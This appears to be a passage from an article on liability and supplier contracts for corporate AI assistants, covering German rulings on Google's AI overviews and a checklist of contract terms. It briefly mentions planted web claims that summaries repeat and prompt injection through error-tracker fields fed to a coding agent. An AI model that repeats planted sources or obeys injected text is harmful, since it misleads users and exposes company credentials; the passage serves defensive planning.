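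Neither ruling gives much guidance on planted claims. The Munich court put most weight on statements that no source contained, and it expected Google to check the summary against its sources. A summary that faithfully repeats a planted page would pass that check. In a statement reprinted by Security Management, a Google spokesperson defended the overviews as "designed to reflect the information that exists on the web", and attackers rely on that design. The court's other reasons, such as the summary's own wording and Google's control of the system, might still make Google liable. However, the judgment protects businesses that an answer defames, not an employee who bought worthless software on an assistant's advice.

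The example company's assistant answers only the company's staff, so the company has little exposure to such claims. If it offered the assistant to customers, it could be in Google's position, but with less control over the model than Google has over its own.

### What a contract can settle

In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker advises companies that deploy such systems to make sure they can trace an answer to its sources, investigate complaints and correct mistakes. A company that buys its assistant or coding agent can do this only if the vendor provides the necessary data, so the contract should cover access to that data.

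| Matter | What to ask of the supplier | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Records | An export of every request, tool result, source and action, kept for at least six months | Store the records safely and search them |
| Strangers' text | An error tracker that marks or withholds the fields anyone can fill in | Decide which fields the agent receives |
| Changes | Notice before a new model or new default permissions take effect | Repeat the tests |
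| Attacks | A contact and a deadline that cover prompt injection and filter bypasses, whatever the reward programme excludes | Revoke credentials and tell the people affected |
| False answers | A way to block a site at once, a deadline for complaints, and a warning when one new source spreads across customers' answers | Find the employees who relied on the answer |

Promises about records and deadlines are useful because they cover things a supplier controls, and a customer can tell when the supplier breaks them. A promise that the product resists prompt injection is worth little, because no supplier can keep it.

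A firm with 20 developers can't rewrite a large vendor's standard terms, so it will mostly use this list to choose between products. Those terms also tend to cap what the vendor pays, often at about what the customer has spent, which would be far below the $200,000 in the company's estimate.

The company can't leave the choice of permissions to its suppliers either. Sentry supplied the error feed and another firm supplied the agent, but the company connected them on a machine that held its own keys.
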